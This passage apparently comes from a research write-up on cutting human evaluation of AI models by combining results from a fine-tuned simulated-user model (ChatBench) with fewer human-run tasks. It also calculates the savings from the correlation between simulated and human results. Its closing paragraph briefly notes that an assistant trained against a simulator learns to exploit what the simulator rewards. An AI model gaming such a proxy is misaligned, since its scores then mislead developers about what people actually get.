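How many human-run tasks this saves depends on the correlation r between simulated and human results across tasks. With enough simulated runs and a good value for b, the developer needs roughly 1 − r² times as many tasks done by people for the same precision. The fine-tuned ChatBench simulator had a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-4o, which would mean about 40% fewer tasks done by people. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.41, which would have saved only about 17%. Using GPT-4o's own score in place of the simulator would have saved more, at 24%.

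The developer should recalculate the correlation in every trial, because a figure measured before training may be too high afterwards. An assistant trained against a simulator gets better at whatever that simulator rewards, including things people don't need. Using one simulator for training and another for these estimates reduces the problem, but only new results from people can show whether it has gone away.
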